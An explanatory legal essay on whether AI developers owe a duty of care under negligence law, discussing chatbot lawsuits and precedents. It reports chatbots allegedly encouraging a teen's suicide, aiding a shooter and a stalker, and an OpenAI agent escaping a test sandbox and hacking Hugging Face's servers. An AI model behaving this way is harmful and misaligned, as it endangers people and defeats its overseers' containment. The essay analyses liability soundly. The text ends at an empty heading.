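# Misfeasance, nonfeasance and the no-duty-to-rescue rule applied to AI developers

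## Causing harm and failing to prevent it in negligence law

Negligence is the tort, or civil wrong, of injuring someone by failing to take the reasonable care one owed them. In the United States, state judges have mostly developed negligence law case by case, so it varies by state and applies to new technologies even if no legislature has considered them. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that tort law will largely govern how companies develop and release general-purpose AI models until legislators regulate them properly, and that negligence is the part of tort law best suited to this role.

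Whether a company is liable in negligence can depend on the old distinction between misfeasance and nonfeasance. Misfeasance is conduct that creates or increases a risk of harm to others, and nonfeasance is failure to protect someone from a risk that one did not create. People are generally liable for careless misfeasance. Under the no-duty-to-rescue rule, they are not liable for nonfeasance alone, however easy it would have been to help, unless an exception applies. When a chatbot's user goes on to hurt someone, the company will want to describe its part as nonfeasance and the injured person will want to call it misfeasance.

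### Why defendants fight over duty

A plaintiff must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care), that the defendant breached it, and that the breach was the proximate cause of an injury. The proximate cause requirement rules out harms too remote from the carelessness. Without a duty, the claim fails however badly the defendant behaved.

Juries usually decide whether a defendant was careless, but whether the defendant owed a duty is a question of law for the judge. A defendant can raise it at the start of a case in a motion to dismiss (a demurrer in California's state courts), which argues that the case should end even if everything in the complaint is true. Open Casebook's *Duty*, a chapter of an online torts casebook, has the defendant argue that even if it behaved unreasonably, "You still don't have a case." If the judge agrees, a defendant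 company doesn't have to hand over internal emails or safety tests, and no jury hears about them. If the plaintiff wins on duty, the case continues, but the plaintiff must still prove everything else.

### The Restatement rules

The usual starting point is the Restatement of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of common-law rules, which is influential but binds only where a court adopts it. Under section 314 of the Second Restatement (1965), which Abraham and Kendrick (2019) quote in *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty*, the fact that a bystander knows or should know that somebody needs help does not "of itself" oblige the bystander to give it. Section 315 extends the rule to dangerous people. As a Kansas court explained in *Estate of Beckner v. Jensen*, a defendant has no duty to prevent a third person from physically harming someone else by controlling that person, unless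 the defendant has a special relation with either the third person or the victim.

The Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm starts from risk instead. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to use reasonable care. Section 37 is the mirror image: someone whose conduct has not created the risk owes no duty of care, unless a court finds that one of the affirmative duties in sections 38 to 44 applies. (An affirmative duty is a duty to act for another's protection.)

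Bigan, the defendant in the well-known Pennsylvania case *Yania v. Bigan*, ran a strip mine with a deep, water-filled trench. Yania, who ran another mine, came to talk business, jumped into the trench and drowned. His widow alleged that Bigan was negligent in taunting and enticing Yania into jumping, failing to warn him of the danger, and failing to attempt a rescue. The case ended on the pleadings, so no court decided whether these allegations were true. Jones (1959) wrote for the state's supreme court that even on the widow's account, Bigan had "no legal, although a moral, obligation or duty to go to his rescue".

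People tend to forget the condition in that sentence, which is that Bigan would have had to help if he had been legally responsible, even in part, for putting Yania in the water. The rescue claim therefore depended on the taunting claim, which failed because Yania was an adult in full possession of his faculties who chose to jump. Jones allowed that taunting a young child, or a person with a mental disability, might conceivably be negligent. The discussion of taunting is arguably the more interesting half of the opinion for companies whose products act on people mainly through words.

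### Why omissions can still be misfeasance

Misfeasance can include failing to do something, so the distinction between misfeasance and nonfeasance is not simply one between acting and not acting. A driver who does not brake for a pedestrian has omitted something, but courts treat that omission as careless driving, not as a bystander's failure to help.

Under comment c to section 37, the proper question is "whether the actor's entire conduct created a risk of harm", and the driver's entire conduct is driving a car towards a pedestrian. The comment's other example, which is closer to AI, is a seller who fails to warn of a hidden danger in a product. The failure to warn is also an omission, but selling the product created the risk. The California Supreme Court has adopted this test. Justice Kruger, writing for that court in *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), called the words "misfeasance" and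 "nonfeasance" imprecise and easy to misread, since what counts is whether the defendant's activities created or increased the plaintiff's risk.

In *Moch v. Rensselaer Water Co.* (1928), reprinted by Open Casebook, a water company had contracted with a city to supply its fire hydrants but failed to keep up the pressure during a fire, and the owner of a warehouse that burned down sued. Judge Benjamin Cardozo of New York's highest court asked whether the company had "launched a force or instrument of harm" or had only refused "to become an instrument for good". He thought a surgeon who forgets to sterilise the instruments does the first, even though the fault is an omission. The water company had done the second, because it had withheld a benefit from the warehouse owner and had not started the fire.

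### The exceptions

The affirmative duties in sections 38 to 44 are fairly few. The examples come mostly from Abraham and Kendrick.

- Statute (section 38): where a legislature requires people to protect others, a court may recognise a duty of care to match.
- Prior conduct (section 39): a person whose earlier conduct left a continuing risk must take reasonable care to prevent the harm, even if the earlier conduct was blameless. A driver whose car stalls in the road has to do something about oncoming traffic.
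- Special relationship with the victim (section 40): railways owe this duty to passengers, innkeepers to guests, schools to students and employers to employees.
- Special relationship with the dangerous person (section 41): jailers and parents are the standard cases, and since *Tarasoff* (California, 1976) so are therapists whose patients threaten somebody.
- Undertaking (sections 42 and 43): anyone who starts to provide protection must provide it with care, if carelessness would leave people worse off than no protection at all or if somebody relied on it. A school that supplies crossing guards and then lets a shift go unstaffed is the usual illustration.
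- Rescue already begun (section 44): a bystander who does step in has to rescue with reasonable care.

Courts also forbid people to get in the way of other rescuers carelessly, as railways have done by running trains over fire hoses.

### Reasons for the rule, and the trouble with it

The no-duty-to-rescue rule offends most people when they first learn of it. In an example from William Prosser, whose treatise shaped American tort law, an expert swimmer with a boat and a rope at hand has no legal duty to help a drowning stranger and may sit on the dock, smoke, and watch.

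Kruger explained why courts have kept the rule all the same. Courts most often cite liberty, reasoning that a person should be free to decide whether to help a stranger without fearing a lawsuit. The other reasons are practical, since judges would need a standard for how much unselfishness to demand and a way to pick a defendant in situations "where fifty people might fail to rescue". Schwartz and Appel (2011), in *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties Under the Third Restatement*, defended the older limits because clear lines let people know in advance what they must do. They were uneasy about the Third Restatement partly because one of its drafters had co-written a magazine article describing it to trial lawyers as a "powerful new tool".

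Some of these reasons are weaker when the defendant is a company. The liberty argument concerns a person's choice about strangers, so it loses some force when a business is dealing with its own customers. The fifty-rescuers problem mostly disappears when only one company can see the conversation. The worry about standards still applies in full, because someone would have to decide how much monitoring is enough.

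Abraham and Kendrick argue that the distinction underlying the rule does not hold, which is a more basic objection than that the rule is too harsh. Their best evidence is how courts have treated a landlord whose building has bad locks and whose tenant is assaulted by an intruder. Courts once treated this as nonfeasance and found no duty. From the 1970s, many found an affirmative duty, as an exception. Some now say the landlord simply owes ordinary care in running a building, as a driver does in driving. The landlord's behaviour did not change, but judges changed how much of it they counted as the relevant "conduct". CALI's *Duty As a Function of Foreseeability (Socratic Script)* teaches a New Hampshire case of this type, in which the court placed the question "at the confluence of two seemingly contradictory principles of law": people must take care not to expose others to unreasonable risk,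 but they have no general duty to protect others from criminals.

Abraham and Kendrick argue that courts should treat most such disputes as conventional negligence and, where necessary, limit liability by asking whether the precaution was worth taking or whether the harm was foreseeable. Most courts have not adopted this approach. The objection is weak in the case of the stranger on the dock, where they accept that the descriptive line is clear enough. It is strong for businesses that bring people together or sell them things, and AI companies do both. An AI company's missing safeguard resembles a driver's failure to brake if the company is described as "operating a chat service", but a stranger's failure to rescue if it is described as "failing to stop a criminal". The whole-conduct test does not determine which description a judge should start from.

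### How states differ

*Brown* is the fullest recent attempt to put the steps in order. Three athletes were sexually abused as teenagers by their taekwondo coach, who was convicted of the abuse. They sued USA Taekwondo, the sport's governing body, and the US Olympic Committee above it, alleging that both had negligently failed to protect them. A trial court dismissed both claims on demurrer. The Court of Appeal revived the claim against USA Taekwondo, which had registered the coach and could ban him. It upheld the dismissal of the claim against the Olympic Committee because the committee's power to regulate USA Taekwondo gave it no control over the coach.

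The California Supreme Court affirmed, and Kruger's opinion lays down a sequence. A court first looks for a source of duty. If the defendant created or increased the risk, the state's civil code supplies a general duty of care. If not, the plaintiff needs a special relationship or some other recognised ground for an affirmative duty. Only then does the court turn to the policy factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), to decide whether to limit or remove the duty for a whole category of cases. These include:

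- how foreseeable the harm was, how certain it is that the plaintiff suffered it, and how closely it connects to what the defendant did;
- how blameworthy the conduct was, and whether liability would prevent future harm;
- what burden a duty would place on the defendant and the community, and whether insurance is available and affordable.

The athletes had asked the court to let these factors create a duty by themselves, as several lower courts had done, and the court refused. *Rowland* can take a duty away but cannot supply one. An earlier case, *Castaneda v. Olsher*, shows it taking one away. A mobile-home park did have a special relationship with its tenants, yet the court declined to make the park turn away applicants it suspected of gang membership, because such a duty would push landlords into arbitrary discrimination and probably prevent few injuries. (On whether USA Taekwondo or the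 Olympic Committee really had a special relationship with anyone, the justices expressed no view. They decided the framework only.)

Iowa adopted the Third Restatement's account of duty in 2009, but Arizona has rejected it. In Arizona, a plaintiff must prove a duty in every case, either from a special relationship the common law recognises or from public policy. Foreseeability plays no part. In *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018), the Arizona Supreme Court held that an employer using asbestos before 1970 owed no duty to members of the public who came into contact with fibres on its workers' clothes. California's Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion in *Kesner v. Superior Court* (2016), at least for members of the workers' households. An AI company might therefore owe no duty to an injured stranger in Arizona, even if the stranger proves that its conduct created the risk.

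### Two invented companies

Suppose a company called Alder offers the public a chatbot built on its own model. A user writes that he wants to hurt people at a railway station and asks for a plan. The model drafts one, he follows it, and an injured traveller sues Alder. A second company, Birch, also makes chatbots but has never dealt with this man. A Birch employee sees his threat among conversations that Alder's users have made public, believes it, and tells nobody.

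The traveller's claim against Alder is arguable. Alder trained the model, chose to offer it and controlled how it responded, and its system produced the plan when the man asked for it. On the whole-conduct test, the failure to refuse is therefore part of how Alder ran the service, just as a failure to brake is part of how someone drives. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) describe a similar hypothetical in which a criminal uses a carelessly released AI system to build a damaging computer worm, and they think it plausible that the developer is liable under existing law. Their criminal could not have built the worm without the system, or if the system had had reasonable safeguards. That matters a great deal, because if the man could have found an equally good plan elsewhere in ten minutes, Alder will argue that it added nothing to the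 danger.

Alder may also point to *Yania* and say that words addressed to a competent adult are not negligence, though Yania, unlike the traveller, chose his own danger. It will also call the complaint an attempt to make it control a third person, which section 315 does not require without a special relationship. Against this, Kruger read an earlier California case, in which a truck was left unsecured in a high-crime area and stolen, as concerning the owner's own conduct, because leaving the truck there increased the risk of harmful misuse. On the narrower question of whether releasing a chatbot to the public can create a risk at all, a federal judge in Florida let a negligence claim past a motion to dismiss in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Even if a judge finds that Alder owed a duty, the traveller must still prove carelessness and proximate cause.

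Birch is in the same position as the swimmer on the dock. Nothing it built or sold affected the man or the traveller, it has no relationship with either, and it never offered to protect anyone. Under section 314, knowing about the threat does not by itself give Birch a duty to act, even though the employee was sure the threat was real, a warning would have taken one phone call, and Birch understands chatbots better than the police do. If Birch had promised the rival that it would pass on any threats it found, and the rival had cut back its own monitoring because of that promise, Birch could be liable on the basis of an undertaking, even if the man's words and the employee's silence were the same.

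## Whether releasing an AI system counts as creating a risk

If a company creates a risk by training and releasing a chatbot, an injured plaintiff does not need an exception to the no-duty-to-rescue rule. The company's lawyers will argue that on the day of the harm the company only kept its servers running. The plaintiff has to persuade a judge that the relevant conduct began much earlier, with the company's choices about training data, testing and which requests the model should refuse.

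### The argument from training and release

Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, because it covers every activity that foreseeably puts other people at risk of injury, even when nobody has bought anything. A developer might store a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so badly that an insider steals them, give a copy to an outside tester without checking who works there, post the weights online for free, or use the model inside the company. Products liability, the body of law for defective goods, generally requires a sale or other commercial distribution, so it would not cover most of these cases. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence covers them all because in each one the developer's own conduct exposes people to danger.

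How a company releases a model affects what it can later be blamed for. In a closed release, the company keeps the weights and people use the model through a website or a programming interface, so the company can watch for suspicious use, correct the model's behaviour and cut off a user. Ramakrishnan describes this as continuous deployment, so staff who fail to monitor the model's use are running the service badly. This step is important to the argument because monitoring is the part of a developer's work that looks most like rescue.

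In an open release, anyone can download the weights, and anyone with modest technical skill can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The company can no longer monitor or correct the model, so there is little it could fail to do after release, and any misfeasance must lie in the decision to publish or in the earlier testing. Ramakrishnan also credits open release with benefits, such as letting outside researchers study how models work, but these bear on whether publishing was careless, not on whether it created a risk.

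Some people in the industry reject the argument entirely. Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, argued in 2024 that liability should arise only from specific applications built for particular customers, not from the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers should never be liable for misuse or modification of their models, but concedes that judges may have to limit the duty. Courts have limited the duties of other ordinary businesses, ruling for example that car dealers need not check whether their customers hold driving licences. Ramakrishnan also does not expect any court to blame a developer automatically when a university takes its model, carelessly retrains it to diagnose rare diseases, and misdiagnoses a patient.

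Another difficulty is that most of what a chatbot produces is words. *Negligent AI Speech*, Jane Bambauer's 2023 article on duty, approaches the problem from this angle. Tort law has seldom held people liable for bad advice, even when somebody gets hurt. If a chatbot's answer is like careless talk or a mistake in a reference book, a plaintiff may need to show more than that the company made the answer possible. The comparison is reasonable for a wrong fact about mushrooms but less convincing for months of intimate conversation with a child, which the first major chatbot case involved.

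### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025 the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled on motions to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, had died by suicide in February 2024. At that stage Judge Anne Conway had to accept the facts in the complaint as true, so the account that follows is based on allegations.

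Setzer began using Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, in April 2023, when app stores rated it suitable for children twelve and over. Within a couple of months he was dependent on it. He withdrew from his family, left his school basketball team and wrote in a journal that he could not go a day without one character, modelled on a queen from *Game of Thrones*. His therapist did not know about the app and blamed social media. Moments before his death, he asked the character what it would think if he came home to it right then, and it urged him to.

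Garcia also alleged that the characters imitated human habits such as stuttering, that many insisted they were real people, and that the app did not check ages. She alleged that the company's two founders had built a similar model at Google, and that they left and launched their own after Google refused to release it, citing its safety policies. According to Garcia, Google's own employees had warned that users might read too much into a chatbot's words.

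The defendants argued that they owed Setzer no duty because they had no special relationship with him. Garcia replied that control over the chatbot could stand in for custody of the boy, but Conway found no authority for this. Garcia did not need a special relationship, however, because under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), a Florida Supreme Court case about a buried power cable, a duty arises whenever someone's activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others". Florida courts call this a "zone of risk" and also require that the defendant be in a position to control the risk. Conway held that the app's public release had "created a foreseeable risk of harm" and that the defendants could control it. They therefore had a duty either to reduce the risk or to ensure sufficient precautions to protect others from it.

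Judge Conway's order is the clearest judicial support for treating release as misfeasance, but that support is limited. The discussion of duty fills about two of the order's 49 pages. Conway relied on allegations that the defendants knew of the dangers, and a company without such a history might fare better. She also applied a test that is generous to plaintiffs, since Florida lets foreseeable risk create a duty and some states, such as Arizona, do not. She did not explain how releasing a chatbot differs from releasing any other popular product that will foreseeably hurt somebody.

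Garcia still had to prove carelessness and causation. Conway let the products liability claims proceed only where they concerned defects in the app, such as the missing age checks, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She allowed the company to invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. She also let the claims against Google proceed, on the theory that it had supplied a component and knowingly helped the company. In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle this case and four related ones, as Ramakrishnan notes, so the duty ruling never went to an appeal court.

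### The companies' best precedents

Courts have treated online platforms and device makers much more leniently, and AI companies will want the same treatment. In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a man died after buying drugs from a dealer he had met on a social website where users joined groups by subject. His mother argued that the site's recommendations and email alerts had helped connect him with the dealer. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal of her case. The court reasoned that the site's features worked the same way whatever a group's subject, so they had not created the risk and the company owed the man no duty.

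In *Modisette v. Apple* (2018), a driver on a video call crashed into a family's car, killing a child. Apple had patented a way to lock a phone's functions while its owner was driving but had not installed it. A California appeal court upheld the dismissal of the claim against Apple on demurrer. It relied mainly on the *Rowland* policy factors, finding the link between the phone's design and the crash too remote and the burden of a duty too great. Under the sequence *Brown* later set out, the case concerns removing a duty for policy reasons, so an AI company could cite it even after losing the argument about misfeasance.

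In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack in Istanbul sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for letting the group use their services. The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim, treating the failure to remove these users as passive nonfeasance. The companies' recommendation algorithms did not change this, because they matched the group's posts to interested users as they did all other content. However, the relatives sued under a federal anti-terrorism statute rather than for negligence, so they had to show that the companies had knowingly given substantial help.

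Together, these cases support a serious argument against treating the release of a general-purpose chatbot as creating a risk. The chatbot is available on the same terms to millions of people, almost all of whom use it harmlessly. The company knows statistically that a few of them will be harmed, but so does every company that makes phones or cars. If foreseeable harm somewhere among millions of users were enough, every popular product would "create a risk", and the no-duty-to-rescue rule would give businesses very little protection. A duty might also lead companies to read everyone's conversations or withhold answers that most people need.

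Other courts have been more willing to examine particular designs. The plaintiffs in *Maynard v. Snapchat* (2022) alleged that a driver was using Snapchat's Speed Filter, which displayed a user's speed on a photo or video. They alleged that she was going over 100 miles an hour when she hit another car and badly injured a man in it. The Georgia Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must take reasonable care in choosing a design when it can foresee the risk, even if the user is also misbehaving. It did not decide whether Snap had been careless, and it sent the question of proximate cause back to the lower court. The plaintiffs said that Snap's filter gave the driver a reason to speed, whereas in the Apple case the phone was merely in use when the driver crashed. That difference helps explain the results, although the two states' laws also differ.

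The litigation over social media addiction has moved the same way. In 2023 a federal judge in California held that some design features of social media platforms could count as products. A California state judge held that the platforms were not products, but allowed negligence claims against them to go ahead. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the first of the state cases to reach a verdict, and awarded a young woman about $6 million. The verdict doesn't bind other courts, but it shows that a plaintiff can take a claim about how a platform works, as opposed to what its users post, through a full trial.

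### How far a chatbot resembles a platform

The most important difference is that a chatbot's replies are written by a model the company trained, not by another person. In *Dyroff* the dealer wrote his own messages and the website carried them. Companies can answer that the user steers the conversation, and on Character.AI users could even design their own characters. But Garcia alleged that these custom characters still relied mainly on the company's programming and training data. If the evidence in a case supports that, *Dyroff* is a poor comparison, because the company has supplied the harmful content as well as the means of finding it.

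Tailoring also distinguishes some chatbot conversations from the recommendations in *Taamneh*. The algorithms in that case chose among existing posts, while a chatbot composes an answer for one person and can draw on what that person has just disclosed. Agreeing with a frightened user that his family is plotting against him may make him more dangerous, or put him in more danger, in a way that a ranked list of posts does not. A short factual answer that any encyclopedia would give is much closer to the phone in *Modisette*. A court could sensibly find that a company created the risk in the first conversation and added no risk in the second, even if both took place on the same service.

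(Conway did distinguish *Taamneh*, but on a narrower point. She contrasted Twitter's service, open to everyone, with the computing services that Google had allegedly fitted to Character Technologies' needs. That passage concerned Google's help to another company and not the chatbot's replies to Setzer.)

Control distinguishes AI developers from platforms such as Twitter less than plaintiffs sometimes suppose. A company with a closed model can suspend a user, but so could Twitter, and that power did not turn its inaction into misfeasance. Control matters once there is some other reason to say that the company created the danger, because it means that the company could have done something about it. The developer of an open-weight model has full control until release and almost none afterwards, so a Florida judge would have to decide when the defendant must be "in a position to control the risk".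 The sensible answer is before release, because otherwise a company could escape the duty by releasing the weights, which it cannot undo.

Companies that deny owing a duty often raise two separate defences as well. Section 230, a federal statute, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so it can defeat a claim even where state law recognises a duty. The First Amendment may also bar or limit liability for protected speech, even if the defendant owed a duty of care.

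A company that insists a chatbot's output is its own protected expression makes it harder to present itself as a neutral conduit. Character Technologies avoided part of this problem by relying on its users' right to receive speech.

### When the developer's own agents do the harm

The platform cases are of little help when no user is involved. In July 2026 an AI agent at OpenAI escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, another AI company, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court on November 16. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable because of how OpenAI chose to test its models (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*). He says OpenAI "built dangerous models", tested them without adequate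 monitoring and "failed to keep them contained".

OpenAI made the agents and was running them when they got out, so its failure to contain them is an omission only in the way that a driver's failure to brake is one. OpenAI also could not easily blame the agents, because a California statute, which Ramakrishnan cites, bars defendants from pleading an AI system's autonomy as a defence to civil liability. Misfeasance is therefore easier to show here than in *Garcia*, even though OpenAI had not released anything to the public.

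Even so, the suit may not produce a ruling on the duty of care. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights shared by the whole public, and that its safety promises were deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. A judge could decide all of this without considering what duty OpenAI owed Hugging Face in negligence. OpenAI replies that Bonta has singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports on the incident. Florida's separate suit against OpenAI is more likely to test negligence directly. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*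 lists ten claims in that suit, including two for negligence and one for public nuisance.

If Hugging Face itself sued in negligence, its main problem might be the kind of loss it suffered. The general duty in section 7 of the Third Restatement concerns physical harm, and courts mostly recognise no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss unless the parties have a contract or some other special relationship. Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a stock trader whose parrot escapes and seems to give market tips. Someone who loses money trading on them has no claim, however foreseeable the loss. In another of the article's examples, which closely resembles the break-in, a model repeatedly enters a company's database and damages nothing, but the company has to spend heavily on investigating the intrusions and protecting itself. A person who did this might be breaking federal computer-crime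 law, but on Ramakrishnan's reading the company could recover nothing in tort.

Ramakrishnan calls such gaps "remedial black holes" and wants courts to close them with a new duty. Developers would have to take reasonable care not to create and release agents that commit acts that would be crimes or intentional torts if a human committed them. The nearest precedent is a 2023 decision by New York's highest court, *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners*, which let a negligent-supervision claim proceed against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded an outsider. Ramakrishnan argues that a developer is more closely tied to its agent than the bank was to its employee, because the developer made the agent rather than just hiring it.

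That is a good argument for a duty, but the New York court also stressed that the bank knew, or should have known, that this employee was likely to commit fraud. A plaintiff would need similar evidence about a model. Bonta says the Hugging Face attack was one of "80 known incidents" at OpenAI, and a negligence claim would depend partly on how many of them OpenAI knew about before July.

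## Crimes committed with a model, up to mass casualties

A company that runs a chatbot may be liable when someone uses it to plan a crime, even though that person is usually far more to blame. Under section 19 of the Third Restatement, conduct can lack reasonable care because it "foreseeably combines with or permits" somebody else's misconduct. A caretaker who lends a building's master key to a stranger is careless because the stranger may be a thief, so it would be odd if the theft excused the caretaker. But courts have been reluctant to apply this reasoning to companies that sell to the general public, and AI companies will rely on that reluctance.

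### A radio contest, handguns and fertiliser

In 1970 a Los Angeles rock station with a large teenage audience had a disc jockey drive around the city while it broadcast his location and offered cash to the first listener to reach him. Two teenagers in separate cars chased him at up to 80 miles an hour, and one forced another car onto the center divider, killing its driver, Ronald Weirum. A jury found the station's owner liable, and the California Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975).

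RKO argued that without a special relationship it had no duty to control how its listeners drove. The court answered that special relationships matter only in cases of nonfeasance, and that RKO had created the danger by rewarding speed. The teenagers' recklessness did not excuse RKO, because the risk of such recklessness was what made the contest careless. The court also rejected a free-speech defence, since the First Amendment does not permit physical injury "merely because achieved by word, rather than act". Later California courts have applied *Weirum* narrowly. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), an appeal court refused to hold a singer and his record company liable for a listener's suicide, partly because they had not urged a live audience to do a particular thing immediately.

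Gun makers, unlike RKO, avoided liability in *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001). Shooting victims and their relatives argued in a federal court in Brooklyn that manufacturers sold handguns carelessly through dealers who supplied the illegal market, and a jury awarded damages against three of the companies. The federal appeal court then asked New York's highest court whether the manufacturers owed the victims a duty of care under state law. The New York court said they did not, because the possible plaintiffs were too numerous and the path from a manufacturer through distributors and dealers to a criminal was too long. It left open a claim against a manufacturer that had reason to know that particular distributors were supplying traffickers. In 2005 Congress gave the gun industry immunity from most suits over criminal misuse, with an exception for negligent entrustment. AI developers have no comparable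 statute.

Two federal appeal courts upheld the dismissal of suits against fertiliser companies over bombings. In *Port Authority v. Arcadian* (1999), the owner of the World Trade Center argued that fertiliser makers had long known that terrorists could turn their products into bombs, and should have made them safer before the 1993 attack. The Third Circuit found no duty and no proximate cause, because the bombers had turned ordinary products into something else. In *Gaines-Tabb v. ICI Explosives* (1998), victims of the Oklahoma City bombing alleged that ICI had carelessly sold an explosive-grade product as farm fertiliser. The Tenth Circuit held that the bombers' crime broke the causal chain. It reasoned that building such a bomb was so difficult that the people who could do it were not a "recognizable percentage" of the population.

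RKO knew roughly who was listening and what it was rewarding them for, and it could have changed the contest's rules at almost no cost. The gun and fertiliser companies knew only that a small share of their output would reach criminals, usually through several other sellers whom they did not control. Their products also had lawful uses, such as farming, that a stricter duty would have made more expensive, whereas nobody needed the car chase that RKO's contest encouraged. Judges seldom give usefulness as the official reason for refusing a duty, but its influence is easy to see in the fertiliser cases.

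A chatbot falls between these examples. It is a useful product offered to almost anyone, but a company that hosts its model deals with each user directly, and users often explain what they want. The reasoning in *Gaines-Tabb* may also weaken AI developers' defense. If a crime is unforeseeable because few people know how to commit it, a product that explains difficult things to anyone who asks makes the crime more foreseeable.

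### The Florida State University suit

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, filed *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation* in the federal court in Tallahassee in May 2026. The defendants are several OpenAI entities and the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, who has pleaded not guilty. News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026) lists claims against OpenAI including negligence, defective design, failure to warn and negligent entrustment. Survivors have since filed their own suits, including *Askins v. OpenAI Foundation*.

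Joshi alleges that ChatGPT answered Ikner's questions about weapons, when the student union was busiest and which shootings attract national attention. She also alleges that it reinforced his beliefs and never flagged the exchanges for human review. In the complaint, as quoted by ABC17 News, she says ChatGPT's design created "an obvious and foreseeable risk of harm to the public". This allegation is close to Florida's zone-of-risk test, which Judge Conway applied in *Garcia*, and it lets Joshi plead the case as misfeasance.

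OpenAI asked the court in September 2026 to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI argues that it had no way to know about the gunman's plans and did not owe anyone a warning that might have stopped him. The argument about warning addresses nonfeasance, so even if it succeeds, Joshi can still argue that ChatGPT's own answers made the attack more likely or more deadly.

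The argument about knowledge is more dangerous to Joshi's case. According to CyberScoop, she alleges that Ikner's questions, taken together, gave reason to think he was planning harm, possibly at his own university. But if the exchanges never reached a human reviewer, OpenAI can say that nobody there knew about them. The law normally attributes what employees learn to their employer, but it has no settled rule for information that only a company's software has processed. Joshi can partly avoid this problem by arguing that OpenAI should have built a system to recognise the pattern, but she would then need evidence that such a system was feasible and would have caught Ikner without flagging huge numbers of novelists and worried students.

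OpenAI also says that ChatGPT gave Ikner publicly available information, as KSL's *Lawsuit blames ChatGPT maker OpenAI for helping plan a school shooting* reports. This is mostly an argument about causation, and it is a weaker answer to the alleged encouragement or to help tailored to one person. A separate suit, described in Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, alleges that ChatGPT wrote a North Carolina woman a "personalized plan" for killing her husband.

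Joshi replies that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. *Weirum* supports her in principle, as does *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), in which a federal appeals court let relatives of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals, and OpenAI will not concede any such intent.

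No ruling on OpenAI's motion appears to have been reported by early December 2026. If the judge reads Florida law as Conway did, Joshi has a reasonable chance of establishing a duty, but proximate cause is harder. Under *McCain*, the source of the zone-of-risk test, duty depends only on the general type of danger, while proximate cause depends on the particular facts and is usually decided by a jury if reasonable people could disagree.

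### Negligent entrustment and *Doe v. OpenAI*

A seller who knows that a particular buyer is dangerous faces a much greater risk of liability than the manufacturers in *Hamilton* did. Under the doctrine of negligent entrustment, set out in section 390 of the Second Restatement, someone who supplies an object can be liable for the resulting injuries if he knows or has reason to know that the recipient is likely to use it dangerously. The object need not be defective. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the Florida Supreme Court held that the doctrine covered a shop that sold a rifle to a drunk man, who then shot his former girlfriend.

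In April 2026 a woman using the name Jane Doe sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court over her former boyfriend's use of ChatGPT. Her first claim in *Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) is negligent entrustment. Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed the man's delusions about her for months and helped him produce fake psychological reports, which he sent to people she knew. According to The Decoder, she also alleges that OpenAI's safety system flagged him for "mass casualty weapons" activity and blocked his account, that an employee restored it, and that OpenAI received at least three warnings about him.

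Doe's most useful allegation is that OpenAI "restored his full Pro access", a passage of the complaint quoted in IBTimes UK's *Woman Says ChatGPT Helped Her 'Mentally Unstable' Stalker Find Her*. Restoring access is an act, whereas if OpenAI had never noticed the man, it could describe its conduct as failing to control a stranger. Even without the restoration, each further day of service might count as supplying him again, because OpenAI, unlike a shop that has sold a rifle, still controls what it supplied.

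OpenAI has some good answers. Section 390 applies to a "chattel", meaning a movable object, and an online account is not obviously one. Section 308 suits Doe better, because it covers allowing someone to use a "thing" or engage in an "activity" under the defendant's control. OpenAI might also argue that automated flags are often wrong, so an employee who reverses one isn't necessarily careless. And a flag about mass-casualty weapons does not suggest a risk of stalking, while the harm should result from the kind of risk that made the conduct careless. Doe will probably rely on the other warnings and on a ChatGPT-generated report that she says targeted her by name.

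On 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reported. The order was a temporary emergency measure, and Kahn did not decide whether OpenAI had owed Doe a duty.

### Proposals for catastrophic harm

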